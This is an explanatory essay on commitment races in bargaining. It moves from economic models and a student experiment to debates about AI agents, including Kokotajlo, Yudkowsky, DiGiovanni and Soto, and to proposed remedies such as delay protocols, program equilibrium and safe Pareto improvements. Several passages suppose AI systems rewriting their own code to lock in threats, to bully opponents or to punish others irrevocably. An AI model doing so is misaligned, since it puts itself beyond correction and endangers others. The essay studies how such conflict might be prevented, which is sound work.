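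Vincent Crawford modelled this formally in 1982. Two bargainers each make a demand before knowing how much they would lose by backing down. If the demands are incompatible, each learns their own loss and decides whether to concede. Talks fail if both would lose too much by conceding. The uncertainty matters because, in later models where both sides know these losses from the start, commitment typically affects only who gets what, according to Chlaß and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025).

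Ellingsen and Miettinen reached a bleaker result in a 2008 article. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, they showed that incompatible commitments may be unavoidable if bargainers can attempt to commit only before negotiations start and the attempts may fail. Suppose two bargainers have $10 to divide, and each attempt to commit succeeds with probability *q*. If neither attempt succeeds, they split the money evenly, and if only one does, that bargainer's demand stands. Committing to a modest claim that is compatible with the opponent's is pointless, because a bargainer who waits instead gets whatever the opponent leaves anyway, and may get more if the opponent's attempt fails. Each bargainer therefore chooses between waiting and trying to take everything.

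Trying to take everything earns 10*q* + 5(1 − *q*) against somebody who waits, which is more than the 5 from waiting. Against somebody who is also trying to take everything, trying earns 5(1 − *q*)(1 + *q*), which is more than the 5(1 − *q*) from waiting. So both sides try, and the talks break down whenever both succeed, which happens with probability *q*². If attempts succeed half the time, a quarter of negotiations fail and each side averages $3.75. If they succeed nine times in ten, 81 percent fail and each side averages 95 cents.

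Perfectly reliable commitment can avoid this waste. A bargainer who is certain that the other will take everything gains nothing by committing, so even a small cost is enough to deter them. One side may then take the whole sum without a fight, but an outcome with a high risk of conflict is also possible.

Commitments that wear off do less damage. In the model in Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), both sides open with incompatible demands and agree once either side's commitment happens to lapse, so the deal is delayed rather than lost. The terms are more equal if commitments lapse quickly. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* finds that bargainers who know each other well agree at once, even though conceding carries a penalty, while those who know each other less well may take longer.

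### What people do with the option

Chlaß and Miettinen tested rival commitments on 288 students in Jena. In each pair, the proposer offered a division of 12 euros, which the responder could accept or reject. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. The students played 16 rounds, each with a different partner.

In one version, neither player could commit. In another, the responder could commit to rejecting anything below a chosen amount, and the proposer saw this commitment before making an offer. In the third, both could commit at the same time.

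A selfish responder with the power to commit should claim 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the 2 they would get anyway. Nobody did this, and the average claim was about 6.45. When proposers could commit as well, responders made fewer claims above 6 and more of exactly 6. In theory, proposers should not have used the option, since by waiting they could take whatever the responder had left, but they too tended to commit to an even split. In late rounds, pairs in both versions with commitments lost almost no money, while pairs who couldn't commit still lost some through rejected offers.

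The option to commit therefore helped these students agree, whereas in the Chicken calculation it hinders agreement. They probably did well because an even split was easy to find. They could instead have evenly divided only the 10 euros they gained by agreeing, which would have given the proposer 7 and the responder 5, but 6 each was the more natural choice. People may do worse when no division stands out. They may also overlook the danger of conflicting commitments. Chlaß and Miettinen cite a 2024 experiment by Chen and co-authors in which responders made much the same commitments whether or not they could see the proposer's commitment first.

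### The commitment races problem

In the economic models, bargainers commit at a set stage of the game. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that some agents would want to commit as soon as possible, before they have thought much about anything. He means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He is particularly worried about AI systems that can modify themselves.

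He calls such agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. When two such agents play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel therefore controls what the other does.

An agent commits "first" here if it commits before learning what the other has committed to, regardless of clock time. Each agent learns about the other in the course of its own thinking, so an agent built a century after its opponent can still be first if it commits before studying the opponent and the opponent foresees that it will.

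In a game of Chicken, thinking about an opponent is risky. An agent that works out that its opponent will go straight will want to swerve, and an opponent who expects this reasoning has more reason to go straight. The agent can avoid this by committing before it reasons about its opponent. Each agent therefore gains by committing early, when it knows least, even though agents as a group would do better if they learned more first.

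Kokotajlo thinks the pressure is strongest in acausal bargaining, where the parties never communicate but can model each other's reasoning. An agent cannot bluff there, because the others are in effect observing its thoughts.

Even agents that only want to protect themselves can end up at war. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about commitment races, then rewrite themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet years later, neither can back down.

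Both standards are reasonable, and in the demand game both recommend $5 each. They differ when the players' opportunities differ. Suppose two farms share ten loads of water. The first can use all ten, the second can use at most five, and each load is worth the same to either farm. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, so each farm gets five loads. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each farm the same fraction of the most it could use, here two thirds, so the first gets 6.67 loads and the second 3.33. If the first farmer insists on 6.67 loads and the second on five, their demands exceed the supply by 1.67 loads, and each thinks the other is demanding more than a fair share.

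One objection is that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that people can't bind themselves for life at will, but a program might by changing its code, and that a very powerful agent might have less to fear from retaliation. He argues that the stakes justify more work on preventing disaster, though he doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome.

### Whether sensible agents would race

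Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who act foolishly when presented with a commitment. Under his rule of refusing unfair demands at random, an opponent gains nothing by insisting on $6, even if they committed to it earlier. He recalls doubting that two perfectly rational agents would have to betray each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and recommends the same doubt about a game in which whoever moves first gets $9.

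In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni objects to comparing Chicken and the demand game to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal and only need a way to secure it. In Chicken and the demand game, the players want different agreements. Greater intelligence may help players secure an agreement they both want without helping them settle on one.

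He also points out that a commitment can be a good bet when an agent makes it and still end badly. Suppose an agent must fix its demand before learning whom it will meet, and it believes that 70 percent of opponents accept anything and the rest refuse at random as Yudkowsky recommends. Demanding $9 then earns an average of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5, or about $7.80, so the agent commits to that demand. Opponents who refuse at random keep the agent from profiting at their expense, but they average only about 56 cents against it.

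Refusing high demands deters only players who adjust their demands in response. A player whose demand is already fixed can conclude that the refuser should adjust instead, by giving in.

Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that agents worthy of the name "rational" would probably handle these situations well, but doubts that the agents people actually build will. He also sees a limit to the race, because as more agents defend themselves against exploitation, there is less to gain from trying to exploit them. Committing to go straight earns 4 from an opponent who gives way and 0 from one who doesn't, so it beats a certain 2 only if more than half of all opponents give way.

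Wei Dai is less confident than either that a good solution exists even in theory. He has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's handling of one game into a general decision theory. The answer may be that everyone tries to win the race as cleverly as possible, or that they race and trade in some messy mixture. Dai's doubt seems the fairest reading of the dispute. Yudkowsky shows that a player can refuse to reward those who move first, but this prevents conflict only if they expect the refusal.

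### Why updatelessness does not settle it

Some people hope that highly capable agents will avoid the race by being updateless. Such an agent does not need to hurry to commit, because it can later do whatever it would have wanted to commit to at the beginning.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, such as those made by an agent that had never considered another standard of fairness. But if two updateless agents both refuse to let knowledge of the other's demand influence them, they are again playing simultaneous Chicken. Each goes straight if it thought at the outset that the other would probably swerve.

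Martín Soto explains this as a conflict between learning and bargaining power. An agent that responds to what it learns about its opponent avoids crashes, but it also lets the opponent influence its choice. It can prevent this by ignoring what it learns, but then it has to act on its prior, the beliefs it held before learning anything. In Chicken, going straight is the better choice whenever the chance that the other agent goes straight is below one third. If two agents act on priors that put this chance at one quarter, they will crash even though both calculated correctly.

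The agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, an opponent can influence the decision by influencing the facts. Otherwise, the agent can't use what it has learned. The agent therefore has to choose what to learn from, and Soto doubts that it could do so by any simple rule. Some facts may be safe to learn and others not, and agents with different priors may disagree about which are safe.

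Soto does not conclude that agents should always learn as much as possible. Although agents that stake everything on their priors may be wiped out when those priors are wrong, agents that always adapt may lose most of what they have to those that don't.

### Discovering what one had not considered

A prior can also leave out a possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what a committed agent should do when it discovers such a possibility. A closed-mindedly updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have had if it had known of the possibility from the start, then follows the policy that would have been best under that prior.

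In their example, a game of Chicken, a predictor foresees how Alice will respond and moves first. Alice plans to go straight whatever she sees, because a normal predictor will foresee this and swerve. Only when she sees the predictor go straight does it occur to her that a predictor might be crazy and go straight regardless.

With the payoffs used here, her plan earns 4 against a normal predictor and 0 against a crazy one, while swerving when the predictor goes straight earns 2 against either. If she now decides that she should have put the chance of a crazy predictor above one half, the open-minded policy is to swerve. The threshold falls to 10 percent with the payoffs of Macé and colleagues, in which a crash is relatively worse.

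However, a normal predictor can foresee this too. It then goes straight on purpose, so that Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve. This raises its payoff from 2 to 4 and lowers hers from 4 to 2. She could protect herself by ignoring any discovery that an opponent might exploit, but she would then crash into the predictors who really are crazy. If 60 percent of predictors are crazy, she averages 1.6 by ignoring such discoveries and 2 by acting on them.

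Macé and colleagues show that in general no policy can be both the best under the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the open-minded policy even though opponents can sometimes exploit it. One participant in the discussion of *open minded updatelessness* concedes that setting aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of" would make bad commitments less likely. But Alice would still have to decide what to do once she had thought of a specific possibility.

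How much an agent should revise remains an open question. LessWrong's reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, describes the approach only as allowing some changes in probability without fully updating on the evidence.

### A delay before commitments bind

If the trouble is that each side commits before learning of the other's commitment, as with Schelling's crossed letters, one remedy is to allow time for each side to find out. A proposed protocol called Boomerang does this for any group that registers its commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body.

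Suppose Alice commits to going straight, and a second later Bob does the same without having seen her commitment. The system records both times, and neither commitment becomes binding for a minute. During that minute, each submits a final decision to keep or cancel the commitment. Nobody can change these decisions, or read them until the minute is over. Because Bob committed later, the rules let him, but not Alice, make his decision depend on the other's, so he chooses to cancel if Alice keeps her commitment. When they open the decisions, Alice has kept hers, so Bob's is cancelled and he swerves.

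The seal prevents a second race, in which both sides would hurry to announce that they would not cancel. The protocol also lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment, so Alice cannot safely tell Bob that she plans to keep hers.

If Alice and Bob are equally likely to be first, each averages 3, compared with 2.4 when both can commit without a delay. If Alice is always faster, she always gets 4. Under the protocol, the players still race to commit first, but they no longer crash. An additional rule lets Bob use the waiting time to promise Alice a better deal if she cancels, and lets her make her decision depend on that promise.

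Everyone has to trust the recorded times, and committing outside the system has to be harder or less convincing. Otherwise a player in a hurry will do that instead. Alice might also defeat the secrecy by stating her decision publicly and paying a reliable agent to seal it. And Bob may still go straight to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. Such rules would be easiest to adopt early, before anybody knows who will be fastest.

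### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) argued that agents don't have to hurry to commit. On this view, an agent only has to finish its commitment before it simulates the other side. Until then, the other side's threats can't influence it, so it has time to think carefully. Both sides can commit before simulating each other, as long as they choose commitments that cause little harm if they overlap.

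The essay illustrates this with a pie. Each side commits to taking 51 percent and destroying whatever the other takes above 49 percent. Each also commits to destroying a further half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. When both sides carry out these commitments, each ends up with 47 percent. Their claims overlap by two points, and together they lose six points of the pie. Under the same rule, two sides that each claimed 55 percent would keep 35 percent each, and two that each claimed 60 percent would keep 20 percent each.

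The extra destruction discourages greed. If a side only cut its opponent back to 49 percent, the opponent could claim 70 percent at no risk, since it would get 70 from a side that gives in and 49 from any other. With the extra destruction, a side that claims 70 against an opponent that claims 51 keeps only 28.

The author soon began to doubt the argument, at first because an agent might accidentally imagine the other side too accurately while deciding what to commit to. Within days the author found a more serious flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and give way to anyone who had committed to an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. This would spare it some fights without encouraging ultimatums, because anyone counting on the exception would not qualify. But if agents add the exception, those who commit blindly to an ultimatum win after all, and the race to commit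 resumes.

A commenter answered that refusing an ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to make it, even if whoever made it can no longer withdraw it. If many players bind themselves and then hide how they did it, others will suspect everyone who seems unable to bend. The author found this plausible, but it requires the earlier decision to depend on how others would respond, and committing blindly was meant to remove that dependence. The author still thought the pie rule might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

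### Commitments that depend on the other's program

Players don't have to settle who commits first if each makes a commitment that depends on the other's. Moshe Tennenholtz formalised this idea in 2004 as program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the opponent's program before choosing a move.

In Chicken, a player might submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, swerve; otherwise go straight." If both players submit it, both swerve and each get 3. A player who submits anything else faces an opponent who goes straight, and so gets at most 2. Neither player has a reason to switch programs, and neither has to commit before the other.

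Other pairs of programs are just as stable. One player can submit "always go straight" and the other "always swerve", for payoffs of 4 and 2. Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain a wide range of outcomes in which each player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves, which is 2 in Chicken. Kalai and co-authors proved a similar result in 2010 for commitments that depend on one another. In their model, players can also share a random draw, so they could toss a coin to decide who goes straight and average 3 each without crashing.

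Conditional commitments work well once the players agree on an outcome, but they don't settle which outcome to choose. If one player submits the program that swerves only when facing an identical program and the other submits "always go straight", they crash. Two players who both want to be fair also crash if their programs differ by a single character. More tolerant programs can search for a proof that the other will cooperate, or simulate each other in a way that is guaranteed to stop.

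Both players must trust that the code they read is the code that will run, and each must submit a program before seeing the other's. If one player can submit "always go straight" and show it to an opponent who hasn't written a program yet, that player again moves first and gets 4.

### Revealing private information on conditions

Bargainers may also fight because one of them knows something the other can't check. Suppose two sides are disputing $10, and fighting would cost each of them $2. There is a 30 percent chance that the first side is strong and would win 80 percent of the time. Otherwise it is weak and would win 40 percent of the time. After that cost, a fight is worth $6 to a strong side and $2 to a weak one.

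The second side doesn't know whether its opponent is strong or weak. It could offer $6, which either kind would accept, and keep $4. But it does better by offering $2, which only a weak opponent accepts, because it then has a 70% chance of keeping $8, or $5.60 on average. Three disputes in ten then end in a fight. A strong opponent can't prevent this by saying it is strong, because a weak one would say the same.

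If the first side could prove its strength, there would be no need to fight. But the proof might expose its plans and make it easier to beat. DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton studied programs that disclose information conditionally. The first side's program reveals its strength only if the second side's program has committed to use the information for an agreed purpose, such as paying the first side $1 more than a fight would be worth to it. A strong side then gets $7 and a weak one $3. Nobody fights, and the second side averages $5.80, slightly more than before.

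This removes conflicts that come from uncertainty about the facts, provided that each side can verify the information and the program that will receive it. The programs must also check each other's conditions before revealing anything, because disclosure can't be undone. The sides still have to agree on the payment. If the second side insisted on paying only 10 cents more than the value of a fight, the first side would have the same reason to hold out as it would against any other low offer.

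### Making conflict less harmful

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer take the bargaining failure as given and try to reduce the damage. In their model, people send representatives to play a game for them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves nobody worse off than under the original instructions, however the representatives would have played. The people sending representatives don't have to agree on a fair outcome or estimate how likely a crash is.

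Suppose the two drivers who can commit before a game of Chicken represent other people, who find a way to turn every crash into a minor collision worth 1 to each side instead of 0. If the drivers behave as before, they still collide in 20 percent of games, and each side's average payoff rises from 2.4 to 2.6.

If the drivers take the softer collision into account, they commit 60 percent of the time instead of 40, and when both wait, each goes straight half the time instead of a third. Collisions double to 40 percent of games, and each side averages 2.2, less than it got when a collision was worth 0. For the change to help, the representatives have to keep choosing as though a collision were still worth 0.

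That condition is hard to verify, because each side has to know how the other's representative would have behaved without the agreement. An agent that expects its opponent to back down may even refuse to take part, because it fears that the opponent will demand more once a fight is less dangerous. DiGiovanni makes this point about a similar procedure.

A driver who has already committed to a real crash can't exchange it for a mild one. DiGiovanni therefore thinks people may need to start early on some measures to make cooperative commitments credible, even if they leave other bargaining problems to future AI systems. He considers safe Pareto improvements the closest thing to a solution he knows of, though not a complete one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on them in April 2026.
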